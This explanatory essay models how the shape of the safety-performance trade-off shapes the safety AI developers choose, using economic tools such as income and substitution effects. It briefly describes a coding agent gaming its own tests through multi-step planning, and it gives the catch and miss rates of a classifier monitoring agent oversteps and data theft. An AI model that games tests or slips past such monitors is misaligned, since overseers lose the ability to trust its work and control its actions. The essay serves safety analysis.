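# How the shape of the trade-off between AI safety and performance affects the safety developers choose

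## The safety-performance frontier and why its curvature matters

Developers of AI systems often have to choose between performance and safety. Performance is what makes a system useful, including how hard a task it can do, how fast it works and how rarely it has to stop and ask. Safety is how unlikely the system is to cause serious harm, which formal models usually represent as the probability that no disaster happens. A company can improve performance by giving an AI agent more freedom to act, dropping a filter or cutting testing short, but each of these makes the system less safe. Conversely, making a system safer can reduce its performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) notes that deleting a dangerous ability from a model would be ideal protection against misuse, but may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical.

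The safety-performance frontier is a curve showing the highest safety attainable at each level of performance, given current techniques and resources. A developer below the curve can improve both safety and performance, but a developer on it has to give up some safety to get more performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive web app for exploring competition between AI companies, compares this curve to the trade-off between risk and return in stock-market investing.

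The frontier shows which combinations of safety and performance are possible. The chosen safety level is the safety of the system the developer builds or deploys, and it depends on the developer's aims as well as on the curve. A better safety technique makes more safety available at every level of performance, but it does not by itself determine how safe the resulting systems will be. There are four main views on the effect of such improvements: that they make systems safer, that developers use the gain to increase performance instead, that some safety requires no loss of performance in the first place, and that developers mostly follow rules and outside pressure. Part of the disagreement depends on the shape of the frontier.

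### A filter with two settings

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. Originally, it asked permission by default before doing so. In a newer setting, auto mode, a second AI model (a classifier) examines the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for two versions of this classifier. One is a fast filter that answers yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. The other is the full pipeline, in which the model re-examines whatever the fast filter flagged and reasons before deciding.

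Anthropic ran both on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out. In the results below, performance is the share of harmless actions that go ahead, and safety is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier stops.

| Version | Harmless actions allowed | Real oversteps blocked | Artificial data theft blocked |
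|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 91.5% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| Full pipeline | 99.6% | 83% | 94.3% |

Moving from the fast filter to the full pipeline gains 8.1 points of performance and loses 10.4 points of safety against real oversteps, or about 1.3 points of safety for each point of performance. This ratio is the steepness of the frontier on a graph with safety on the vertical axis and performance on the horizontal. For data theft the ratio is lower, about half a point, so the steepness depends on which danger one counts. The figure for real oversteps is rough because there were only 52 cases, and the gap between the two versions is five or six actions.

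Two more settings can be scored without an experiment: a filter that blocks everything has full safety and no performance, and one that blocks nothing has full performance and no safety. Moving from the filter that blocks everything to the fast filter loses 6.6 points of safety and gains 91.5 points of performance, or 0.07 points of safety lost per point of performance gained. The loss rises to 1.3 per point over the next stretch, and to more than 200 per point over the last 0.4 points of performance, which use up all the remaining safety. A frontier is concave, or bowed out, when each further unit of performance requires giving up more safety than the last. (Some machine-learning papers call this shape convex, because the set of points beneath it is convex.) On a convex, or bowed-in, frontier, the first units of performance require giving up the most safety and later ones require less. One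 filter is weak evidence about the frontiers of whole AI systems.

Anthropic tried to reduce the classifier's misses by rewording its instructions and found no fix "that doesn't cost more than it gains". This suggests that the classifier is roughly on the frontier, at least for the techniques the company tried. Manual approval seems to have been below it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, in each session, swapped one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Manual approval also constantly interrupts the work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a careful reviewer would surely do better. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to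 live systems themselves. But a user who clicks "approve" by habit can switch to auto mode without losing safety or performance. The curvature of the frontier starts to matter once developers have no such easy improvements left to make.

### How a developer picks a point

Suppose the developer has a payoff U(s, p) that rises with both safety s and performance p. Combinations of s and p that it values equally form a payoff contour. The developer wants the highest contour that still touches the frontier. If the two curves meet between the frontier's endpoints, they touch without crossing, so they have the same slope there, which is called the tangency condition.

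In symbols, write the frontier as s = f(p). The developer maximises U(f(p), p), and setting the derivative to zero gives

−f′(p) = U_p / U_s

where U_p and U_s are the gains in payoff from a little more performance and a little more safety. The left side is the price of performance. The right side is the most safety the developer would give up for one more unit of performance. While the price is below that amount, the developer gains by pushing performance further; once the price is above it, the developer has gone too far.

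A point where the frontier and the contour have equal slopes is a maximum only if the frontier bends away from the contour so that it lies below it on both sides. If the frontier bends the other way and lies above the contour, that point is the worst in its neighbourhood, and the developer does better by moving along the frontier in either direction. The developer then ends up at a corner, meaning one end of the frontier, where it is either as safe as possible or at the performance ceiling, the highest performance it can currently reach however much risk it accepts.

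Firms with the same technology can choose quite different levels of safety because their payoffs over performance and safety can differ. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and three others that adapt it for their own uses, each with its own payoff.

### When safety and performance trade at a fixed rate

A simple family of frontiers makes the effect of curvature easy to compute:

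s = 1 − p^n

Performance p ranges from 0 to a ceiling of 1. Every curve in the family runs from full safety at zero performance to zero safety at full performance, and the exponent n sets its shape in between. At n = 1 the curve is a straight line. At n = 2 it bows outward, so raising performance from 0 to 0.5 lowers safety by 0.25, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers safety by another 0.75. At n = 0.5 it bows inward, and the same two steps lower safety by about 0.71 and 0.29.

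This family follows from ordinary assumptions about research. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a developer divides a resource such as computing power between performance work and safety work. One parameter, β, is the percentage gain in performance from spending one per cent more computing power on it. Another, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises. In a simple case, θ is zero, the developer has one unit of computing power, and safety grows in proportion to the share spent on it. With suitable units, reaching performance p uses p^(1/β) of the budget and leaves the rest for safety, so s = 1 − p^(1/β). This is the family above with n = 1/β. If doubling performance takes four times the computing power, for example, n is 2. The frontier therefore bows out when performance work has diminishing returns and bows in when it has increasing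 returns.

Now let the developer maximise w·s + p. The weight w is how many units of performance a full unit of safety is worth to it, and the rate never changes. A commercial rival or an impatient investor might lower w; a worried regulator or customer might raise it. The payoff contours are straight lines, and the developer will give up 1/w of safety for each unit of performance. For n above 1, tangency requires n·p^(n−1) = 1/w, which gives

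p = (1/(wn))^(1/(n−1)) and s = 1 − (wn)^(−n/(n−1))

as long as wn is greater than 1. If it is not, the developer goes to the performance ceiling and chooses no safety at all. The table gives the chosen safety level for four frontiers as w falls.

| Frontier | w = 1 | w = 0.95 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4 (sharply bowed out) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| n = 2 (bowed out) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
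| n = 1.1 (nearly straight) | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| n = 0.5 (bowed in) | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With n = 2, a developer that comes to care a fifth less about safety lowers its chosen safety level from 0.75 to about 0.61. With n = 1.1, caring one twentieth less lowers the level from about 0.65 to 0.38, and caring one tenth less lowers it to zero. The results differ because the safety lost per extra unit of performance rises much faster on the n = 2 frontier. There it equals 2p, so it rises from 0.2 when performance is 0.1 to 2 at the ceiling, and a developer willing to give up slightly more safety per unit adds only a little performance before reaching its new limit. On the n = 1.1 frontier, the loss per unit rises only from about 0.87 to 1.1 over the same range, so a similar change in willingness leads the developer to add much more performance. A developer willing to give up more than 1.1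 units of safety per unit of performance goes all the way to the ceiling, where safety is zero.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, and a one per cent fall in w raises it by about n/(n−1) per cent, which is 1.3 per cent for n = 4, 2 per cent for n = 2 and 11 per cent for n = 1.1. Small pressures therefore change the developer's choice much more when the frontier is nearly straight than when it is sharply bowed out. The same is true of pressure towards safety. A campaign that makes a developer care five per cent more about safety would lower the chance of disaster only a little at n = 4 but a great deal at n = 1.1.

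(The rows of the table differ in more than curvature. A higher n also means more safety at every intermediate level of performance, so the safer choices in the upper rows partly reflect a better frontier. How a shift in the frontier acts on the choice is a question of its own.)

With a bowed-in frontier, by contrast, no weight on safety makes the developer choose a point between the two ends. With n = 0.5 and w = 1, the slopes are equal at p = 0.25 and s = 0.5, where the payoff is 0.75, the lowest on the frontier. Either end gives a payoff of 1, so the developer is indifferent between them. With w at 1.01 it chooses full safety and no performance, which amounts to not building the system. With w at 0.99 it chooses full performance and no safety.

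This is true of weighted sums in general. Neussel and Stein (2026), in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, call a point "supported" if some choice of weights makes it the best one. They work with quantities to minimise, so for AI these would be risk and lost performance rather than safety and performance. A point is efficient if no other attainable point beats it on both counts. A standard result in their field is that if the attainable set, together with everything worse than it, is convex, then every efficient point is supported. Without convexity, some efficient points may not be the best under any choice of weights.

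### Bowed-in frontiers and harmful side effects

William Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972 that harmful side effects between industries, such as pollution, can make a production set non-convex, so that its frontier bows inward. For example, a factory's smoke might dirty the washing of a nearby laundry. When the factory is small, the laundry works at full capacity, so a little smoke spoils a lot of washing. By the time the factory is large, the laundry has shrunk, and more smoke spoils little. The first units of factory output therefore reduce the laundry's output more than later units do.

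Baumol and Oates show in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter of their textbook on environmental policy, that strong enough side effects leave society with several separate local optima instead of one. In an economy with constant returns everywhere, even a minor side effect can have this result. The computing-power model above is similarly sensitive to small side effects. If both kinds of work have constant returns and θ is zero, the frontier is the straight line s = 1 − p. If performance makes safety even slightly harder, the frontier becomes s = (1 − p)·p^(−θ), where s is now an amount of safety that can exceed one. This curve is bowed in for every positive θ. The harm is not external in the economist's sense, because both kinds of work belong to the same developer, but it has the same effect on the frontier's shape.

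Such a shape leads to specialisation and sudden jumps. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade spatial separation and environment*, who credit Baumol and Bradford with the original result, study a country with a polluting industry that harms another industry. When the country opens to trade, a very small change in prices can cause a large change in its environmental quality, because the country tends to specialise. The developer with n = 0.5 jumps in the same way when w slips below 1. Baumol and Oates add that taxes and prices move an economy around its production set but cannot alter the set's shape, which depends on technology. Likewise, pressure on a developer changes w but not n, which only a change in technique can alter.

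### When a disaster wipes out the payoff

The fixed rate of exchange is a strong assumption because it implies that a developer with no safety at all still gets the full value of its performance. This is odd for a system that could cause a catastrophe, and doubtful even for ordinary products. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless both performance and safety are high. Modeling Cooperation describes companies that benefit from a more capable system only if they avoid a disaster.

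The simplest payoff with this feature is s·p, the probability of no disaster times the value of the system if there is none. On the same family of frontiers the developer maximises p − p^(n+1). Setting the derivative to zero gives p^n = 1/(n+1), and so

s = n/(n+1)

| Frontier | Chosen performance | Chosen safety | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0.5 | 0.44 | 1/3 | 0.15 |
| n = 1 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
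| n = 2 | 0.58 | 2/3 | 0.38 |
| n = 4 | 0.67 | 4/5 | 0.53 |

The bowed-in frontier gave an all-or-nothing choice before, but changing the payoff to s·p moves the choice to the middle. Both ends of the curve are now worth nothing, since one has no performance and the other is certain disaster. The contours of s·p are also bowed in, and more strongly than the frontier. At the chosen point for n = 0.5, both curves have a slope of −0.75, but the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is about 0.84 for the frontier and 3.38 for the contour. The frontier therefore stays beneath the contour on both sides, and the tangency is a true maximum. Whether the developer chooses a middle point or a corner depends on the frontier's curvature relative to that of the payoff contours.

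Sensitivity to pressure also changes. Suppose the developer maximises s^a·p, where a is the importance it gives to safety and a = 1 is the case above. Chosen safety is then an/(1 + an). On the nearly straight frontier, n = 1.1, cutting a from 1 to 0.95 lowers safety from 0.524 to 0.511. Under the fixed rate, a 5% cut in the weight on safety lowered it from 0.65 to 0.38. The two weights are not quite equivalent, but the contrast is large enough to show that a nearly straight frontier makes chosen safety very sensitive to small changes in the weight only when the payoff contours are nearly straight too.

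An intermediate choice can still be unsafe. With n = 0.5 the developer accepts a two-in-three chance of disaster, and with n = 4 still one in five, because it counts the loss of its own prize but not the harm to everybody else. Suppose it also counts a harm h from disaster, measured on a scale where a system at the performance ceiling is worth 1. It then maximises s·p − h(1 − s). With n = 2 and h = 1, chosen safety rises from 2/3 to 8/9. On the bowed-in frontier with n = 0.5, chosen safety rises gradually from 1/3 to 1/2 as h grows from zero to 0.25. Past 0.25 the jump returns as chosen safety leaps to 1, and the developer does not build the system. Counting the harm flattens the payoff contours until the frontier is more curved than they are over the relevant range.

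These results come from a model with one developer, a known frontier and no rivals. They show which assumptions matter for the developer's choice. It is an empirical question whether any actual company's payoff is more like a weighted sum or a product, and the answer could well differ between a chatbot that sometimes offends people and a system that could help to build a weapon.

### The shape depends on the units

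Calling a frontier "convex" or "concave" can mislead, because the contours matter as much as the frontier and the shapes of both depend on the scales of the axes. For example, take the bowed-out frontier s = 1 − p² and suppose we report performance as q = p⁴ instead of p. The available systems and their performance ranking stay the same, but the frontier becomes s = 1 − √q, the bowed-in curve of the earlier example. A developer that valued p at a fixed rate, with w = 1, still chooses the system with p = 0.5 and s = 0.75, which now has q = 0.0625. Its contours bend along with the frontier, so the two are still tangent at that system.

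The frontier's shape is meaningful by itself only when the developer values each additional unit equally. This is seldom true of benchmark scores. Going from 90% to 95% of tasks done correctly may be worth very little to a company, or it may be worth more than all the earlier gains because customers can then leave the system unattended. In the second case, a frontier that looks bowed out when performance is measured by benchmark score could be bowed in when it is measured by revenue.

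The same problem arises when measuring safety. Suppose a frontier gives the odds of avoiding disaster as (1 − p)/p. The frontier is bowed in when safety is measured in odds, but when safety is measured as a probability, it becomes the straight line 1 − p. Probability is the natural scale for a developer that cares about expected outcomes, because expected payoff changes in proportion to it. The share of dangerous commands that a filter blocks is a different quantity, and its relation to the probability of disaster depends on how often such commands occur and how bad they are.

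The product payoff fits the same pattern. Maximising s·p is the same as maximising log s + log p, which weights the two terms equally and has straight-line contours on logarithmic axes. Every frontier in the family s = 1 − p^n is bowed out on those axes, whatever the value of n, which is why n = 0.5 gave a middle choice.

Neussel and Stein prove a general version for problems in which less of each quantity is better. They call a point supported if it is the best choice under some weighted sum. Under a smoothness condition, rescaling each quantity is guaranteed to keep every supported point supported if and only if the rescaling function is increasing and convex, meaning that it stretches large values more than small ones. Such a rescaling can also make new points supported. They cite an earlier result that, with finitely many options, raising each quantity to a high enough power makes every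 efficient option supported. For a developer, the convex function could be a dislike of risk that grows faster than the risk itself. On the frontier with n = 0.5, risk is the square root of performance, so a developer that minds the fourth power of risk faces a penalty of p², just as if n were 2. If it weights performance and this penalty equally, it chooses half the maximum performance and a safety of about 0.29. A developer that minds risk in simple proportion would always choose one end of the same frontier.

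## How a shift in the frontier splits into income and substitution effects

A better safety technique moves the frontier outward, so a developer can have more safety, more performance or some of both. The developer is better off, and how much safety it must give up for more performance may also have changed. Economists study these two changes separately, as the income effect and the substitution effect. The Minneapolis Fed traces the method to a 1915 paper by Eugen Slutsky, whose result John Hicks and R.G.D. Allen rediscovered 19 years later.

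### A gift and a pay rise

CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the example of a summer job to explain the method. A student has a 70-day break and can work in a shop for $90 a day. She likes both money and free time, and her best plan is to take 34 days off and earn $3,240.

Suppose someone gives her $1,000. A free day still costs her $90 in lost wages, but because she is richer, she takes 39 days off instead of 34. This is a pure income effect. Another student with different tastes might still take 34 days off and spend the whole $1,000.

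Now suppose that instead of the gift, a superstore offers her $130 a day. She is again better off, which on its own would lead her to take more time off, but each free day now costs her $130 in lost pay. She ends up taking 30 free days, four fewer than at the start. To separate the two effects, CORE Econ considers how many free days she would take if she still earned $90 a day but had enough extra money to be as well off as the pay rise makes her. She would take 41.5. The income effect is therefore 7.5 more free days, and the substitution effect, which comes from the higher cost of a free day, is 11.5 fewer. CORE Econ adds that the substitution effect would be smaller for someone with many domestic responsibilities, who cannot easily give up free time for money.

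A developer that trades safety for performance faces a similar choice, with safety in place of free time and performance in place of money. The income effect is the change in its choice from being better off while the safety it gives up for each unit of performance stays the same. The substitution effect is the change due only to a new rate of trade-off between the two, with the developer's payoff held at its old level. "Cheaper safety" can resemble the gift or the pay rise, or it can reduce the performance the developer gives up for each unit of safety, and the developer responds differently in each case.

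### The same safety added at every level of performance

Suppose that tighter security at a data centre lowers the chance that someone steals a model and causes a disaster with it. If this cuts the risk by ten percentage points however good the model is, the frontier s = 1 − p² becomes s = 1.1 − p². (The gain has to be smaller at the safe end, because safety cannot exceed 1. It would probably vary elsewhere too, since thieves have more reason to steal a better model.)

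The slope at each level of performance is the same as before, so there is only an income effect. The developer with a fixed exchange rate maximises w·s + p. If w is 1, it stops adding performance when another unit would reduce safety by one unit. This happens at p = 0.5 on both the old and new frontiers, so the developer takes the whole gain as safety, which rises from 0.75 to 0.85.

A developer that maximises s·p keeps two thirds of the gain as safety and takes the rest as performance. Its safety rises from 0.67 to 0.73 and its performance from 0.58 to 0.61. Extra performance is worth more to the developer when a disaster is less likely, because it is more likely to collect the benefit.

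That fraction depends on the frontier's curvature. On a straight frontier with the same slope at the starting point, the developer would keep only half as safety. On the bowed-out frontier, each additional unit of performance requires giving up more safety than the last, which discourages the developer from going as far. For the family s = 1 − p^n, the fraction kept as safety is n/(n+1), so it is a third at n = 0.5 and four fifths at n = 4. Textbook treatments of consumer choice mostly use straight budget lines, but two older economics papers examine curved ones. Edlefsen (1981), in *The Comparative Statics of Hedonic Price Functions and Other Nonlinear Constraints*, found that most of the standard results still apply, but that the curvature systematically affects the individual income and substitution effects. Blomquist (1989), in *Comparative Statics for Utility Maximization Models with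 Nonlinear Budget Constraints*, derived conditions under which the properties of demand with straight budget lines carry over to curved ones.

### Risk cut in proportion at every level of performance

Unlike a lock, a monitor that catches three out of four dangerous actions removes about three quarters of the risk, whether the system was fairly safe or very dangerous to begin with. This assumes that every dangerous action is equally likely to cause a disaster and that disasters are rare. On the frontier s = 1 − p² the risk is p², so the monitor adds 0.03 to safety at p = 0.2 and 0.48 at p = 0.8. Because riskier systems gain more safety, the frontier flattens, and developers give up less safety for each increase in performance. This change corresponds to the pay rise, and its substitution effect pushes developers towards less safety.

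Formal models often assume this kind of improvement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies racing through a period of very fast progress. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the monthly rate of catastrophe by e^(−S). A year of research at the model's normal pace cuts that rate to about 36% of what it would have been, at every later level of capability. The 36% is an assumption, because Gan set the pace of learning to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Real techniques might work less well on more capable systems, in which case the frontier would flatten less or even become steeper.

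To work through an example, write the frontier as

s = 1 − p²/T

where T is the state of safety technology. The frontier used so far has T = 1. Raising T to 4 cuts the risk by three quarters at every level of performance, as the monitor does. Suppose too that the performance ceiling is high enough not to interfere.

With payoff s·p, the developer maximises p − p³/T. Setting the derivative to zero gives p² = T/3, so s = 2/3 for any T. When T rises from 1 to 4, the developer doubles performance from 0.58 to 1.15 and keeps safety at 2/3.

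Safety stays unchanged because the income and substitution effects cancel. To isolate the substitution effect, we keep the new frontier's slope but remove the developer's gain. We subtract the same amount of safety at every level of performance, which gives the frontier s = A − p²/4 with A below 1, and lower A until the best available payoff returns to its old value of 0.385. The developer's best choice on such a frontier has p² = 4A/3 and s = 2A/3, and the payoff reaches 0.385 when A is about 0.63.

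| Frontier | Performance | Safety | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old frontier (T = 1) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.385 |
| New frontier, lowered by 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.385 |
| New frontier (T = 4) | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.770 |

The substitution effect would by itself lower safety from 0.67 to 0.42, because each unit of performance now requires giving up less safety. The income effect, which comes from the developer being better off overall, raises safety back to 0.67 and also raises performance from 0.92 to 1.15.

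There is a simple reason why the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting risk by three quarters on this frontier is the same as doubling the performance available at each level of safety. With payoff s·p, every level of safety is then worth exactly twice what it was, so whichever was best before is still best. (On an exponential frontier, s = e^(−p/T), chosen safety also stays fixed, at about 0.37.)

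The product s·p is a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies powers of the quantities someone values. A textbook appendix from Macmillan notes that with such a function the demand for one good does not depend on the price of the other, and calls this "a quirk" of the function. Other payoffs give different results. For the developer with a fixed exchange rate and w = 1, chosen safety falls from 0.75 to 0.5 if technology halves the risk at each level of performance, and to zero if it cuts the risk by three quarters. Being better off does not change how much performance this developer wants, so nothing offsets the incentive to seek more performance now that it requires giving up less safety.

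Safety rises instead if the value of performance levels off. Suppose the payoff is s·p/(1 + p), so that even unlimited performance is worth only twice as much as p = 1. Cutting the risk at every level of performance by three quarters then raises chosen safety from 0.75 to 0.79, while performance rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The developer still adds performance, but further increases soon add little to the payoff. A proportional cut in risk can therefore lower safety, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on how readily the developer accepts performance in place of safety.

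### A lower performance cost of safety

Engineers can also improve the safe version of a system without improving the unsafe one. For example, if a safety filter slows a model down, they can make the filter faster, which doesn't change the speed of the unfiltered model. Shah and colleagues expect that expanding the frontier will typically mean improving the performance of a safe design in this way, so that using it means giving up less overall.

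Suppose engineers halve the performance lost at every level of safety. The frontier s = 1 − p² is the same curve as p = √(1 − s), with a top performance of 1 at zero safety. Halving the loss gives

p = ½ + ½√(1 − s)

The top performance is still 1, but a system with safety of 2/3 now has performance of 0.79 instead of 0.58, and a fully safe system has performance of 0.5 instead of 0.

At any given level of safety, a further unit of safety now requires giving up half as much performance. A developer with payoff s·p responds by raising safety from 0.67 to 0.89 and performance from 0.58 to 0.67. To separate the two effects, we can subtract the same amount of performance at every level of safety until the developer's best payoff is back at its original 0.385. The developer then chooses safety of 0.81 and performance of 0.47. The substitution effect, which comes from the smaller sacrifice of performance,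 therefore raises safety from 0.67 to 0.81. The income effect, which comes from being better off, raises safety from 0.81 to 0.89 and performance from 0.47 to 0.67. The developer with a fixed exchange rate also increases safety, from 0.75 to 0.94.

A developer that cares very little about disasters may already be at the performance ceiling, with no safety. It gains from a faster filter only if adding safety then reduces performance by little enough that the developer chooses to add some.

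### Whether a better-off developer wants more safety

In the filter example, both effects favour safety only if safety is a normal good, meaning one that people choose more of when they become better off. All the payoffs used here have this property. CORE Econ assumes that the income effect is positive or zero for most goods, but it is less clear whether this is right for safety in AI development.

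The main argument in favour comes from models of economic growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how a society will "pivot to safety", accepting slower growth for better odds of survival, if extra consumption is worth less and less to people as they get richer while the value of surviving keeps growing. It suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be such a pivot. But the argument is about a whole society, which suffers all the harm from a catastrophe, whereas an AI company suffers only part of it. The company's investors may also value the tenth billion dollars of profit about as much as the first.

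*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by the economist who also modelled racing companies, examines how a regulator would divide a company's computing power. Under the paper's baseline conditions, the company should do more of its safety work early, relative to the computing power that serves customers, even though the total supply of computing power keeps growing. Gan gives three reasons why this pattern differs from the one in the growth models: the regulator counts a lost unit of service equally at every date, the danger ends when the period of fast progress does, and learning about safety depends on the share of computing power spent on it, not the amount. These assumptions are mostly about timing and learning, so the result is weak evidence about whether richer companies care more or less about safety.

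*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses the question more directly, because it models rival firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrive sooner in expectation, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cheaper computing power, which also makes developers better off, can likewise raise or lower safety. Extra resources are not quite the same as a uniform gain in safety, and both models include rivals, but these results are reason enough not to assume that the income effect is positive.

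### How the split depends on the compensation

The total change in a developer's choice depends on its payoff and the two frontiers, but the division into income and substitution effects also depends on how one takes the developer's gain away. *Hicks versus Slutsky* (Ioan and Ioan, 2025) compares two standard methods for Cobb–Douglas preferences. Hicks's method adjusts a person's income so that they are as well off as before the price change, while Slutsky's adjusts it so that they can just afford what they chose before. Both give the same total, but when a price falls, Hicks's method assigns more of the change to the income effect.

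The calculation above for the proportional cut in risk used Hicks's method, and safety fell to 0.42 before recovering. Slutsky's method lowers the new frontier by only 0.25, so that it passes through the developer's old choice, and the developer then picks performance of 1 and safety of 0.5. Hicks's method gives an intermediate safety of 0.52 if we take away performance instead of safety. Safety ends at 2/3 in all three cases.

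CORE Econ's procedure, which holds the student at her new level of wellbeing, does not work here. Raising the old frontier until the developer's payoff reached 0.77 would make its preferred safety 1.06, but safety is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

On a curved frontier, the sign of the substitution effect can depend on whether the method takes away performance or safety. In the example of the faster filter, taking away performance gave an intermediate safety of 0.81, above the starting level of 0.67, while taking away safety gives 0.62, slightly below it. This happens because halving the performance given up for safety makes the frontier steeper at a given level of safety but, around the developer's old choice, flatter at a given level of performance. The split helps explain why a developer responds as it does, but a forecast of how safe its systems will be should use the total effect.

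### Curvature sets the level and the kind of shift sets the direction

The table shows the safety level that a developer with payoff s·p chooses on four frontiers of the form s = 1 − p^n, before and after each kind of improvement.

| Frontier | Before | Safety up by 0.1 everywhere | Risk cut by three quarters | Performance cost of safety cut by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0.5 (bowed in) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
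| n = 1 (straight) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| n = 2 (bowed out) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| n = 4 (sharply bowed out) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Safety rises down each column as the frontier becomes more bowed out. Within each row, safety rises with a uniform gain, stays the same with a proportional cut in risk, and rises when safety requires giving up less performance. The frontier's curvature thus determines how much safety the developer chooses, but predicting whether a new technique will make systems safer also requires knowing what kind of shift it causes.

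A big enough improvement can overturn the ranking by curvature. If engineers halve the performance lost to safety instead of cutting it by a tenth, developers on the straight and bowed-in frontiers choose full safety, ahead of the 0.89 and 0.92 chosen on the bowed-out ones. They can now have half the top performance at no risk, and the next units of performance would require giving up too much safety. The pattern also changes if the performance ceiling stays at 1 in the n = 2 row. A developer whose risk falls by three quarters then cannot double its performance, so it stops at the ceiling with safety of 0.75 and keeps part of the improvement as extra safety.

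A different payoff would change the column for the proportional cut in risk the most. In the other two columns, safety still rises as long as it is a normal good and the developer is not stuck at a corner solution. With a proportional cut, the income and substitution effects pull in opposite directions, and which one is stronger depends on the payoff.

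## The view that cheaper safety makes systems safer

Many researchers who develop safety techniques want to lower the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is what developers give up to make an AI system safe instead of building the unsafe alternative. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* notes that the word "tax" can mislead, because developers give up time, computing power and performance as well as money. A company will probably refuse to make a system safe if that means losing half the system's performance, but probably not if it means losing 1%. Researchers may be unable to change what companies want, but they can make the safe option easier to choose.

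### Paying the tax and lowering it

EA Forum's *alignment tax* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading individual companies or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Persuasion changes the developer's payoff, while reducing the tax changes the frontier. (A comment by Rohin Shah on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) points out that the tax there covers only the work of getting a system to try to do what people want, not the work of making it competent. Most later writers use the term more broadly.)

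The two approaches complement each other. When the tax is low, a company gives up less by signing a safety agreement and gains less by secretly breaking it, so agreements should be easier to reach and to keep.

Shah later led Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, which adopts the second approach. For each design choice that trades safety against performance, Shah and colleagues aim to "expand the Pareto frontier", their name for the safety-performance frontier. For example, an agent may learn to cheat by planning many steps ahead, as when a coding agent writes easy tests so that its later code will pass them. Developers can prevent this by training the agent only on the short-term results of its actions, but it may then never learn to plan. An overseer could remedy this by also rewarding steps that look like good planning, which encourages the agent to plan without rewarding it for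 tricks that succeed only later. The paper cites experiments in which this combination avoided multi-step cheating.

Expected performance loss also influences which techniques the researchers pursue. Shah and colleagues expect that designing agents to optimise less strongly, for example by picking at random from the best few per cent of actions, would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. They also recommend measuring each trade-off in conditions close to real use, because a developer must often settle on one design.

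It can be hard to tell whether a new technique reduces the performance lost at a given level of safety or only trades one for the other. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), training AI agents for safety and helpfulness together moved them along the existing trade-off line without clearly improving both, even though some training examples scored highly on both.

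### Better techniques and a larger safety budget

Buck Shlegeris makes a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful goals.) Better safety technology gives a developer more safety for the same loss of usefulness, while a larger safety budget means the developer is willing to lose more usefulness. That loss can range from the effect of some extra precautions to not training or deploying a model at all.

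Shlegeris describes two situations where this model applies. In one, the developer cares less about the danger than some of its staff do. Those staff can threaten to quit, so the developer agrees to safety measures up to some total cost and lets them choose which. They choose the measures that give the most safety for that cost.

Cheaper safety works very well here. The table shows the level of safety when the frontier is s = 1 − p², the performance ceiling is 1, and the company is willing to give up 0.2 or 0.3 of performance.

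| Technology | Budget of 0.2 | Budget of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frontier | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Performance cost of safety halved | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Risk cut by three quarters | 0.84 | 0.88 |

With a fixed budget, performance stays at 0.8 or 0.7 whatever the technology, so the whole improvement goes into safety. A developer with payoff s·p would instead use the entire benefit of the proportional cut in risk to raise performance. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the budget is fixed. A company that learns its staff can now achieve the same safety with half the budget may give them only half.

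In the other situation, which Shlegeris calls the "rushed reasonable developer", the company has the right values but cannot wait. It might have a competitor a year behind and believe that it would be disastrous if the competitor caught up. In one of his definitions for this case, safety is the chance that the company's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness is the chance that nobody else causes one. If the two are independent, the chance of no catastrophe at all is s·p, so the product payoff now includes everybody's losses.

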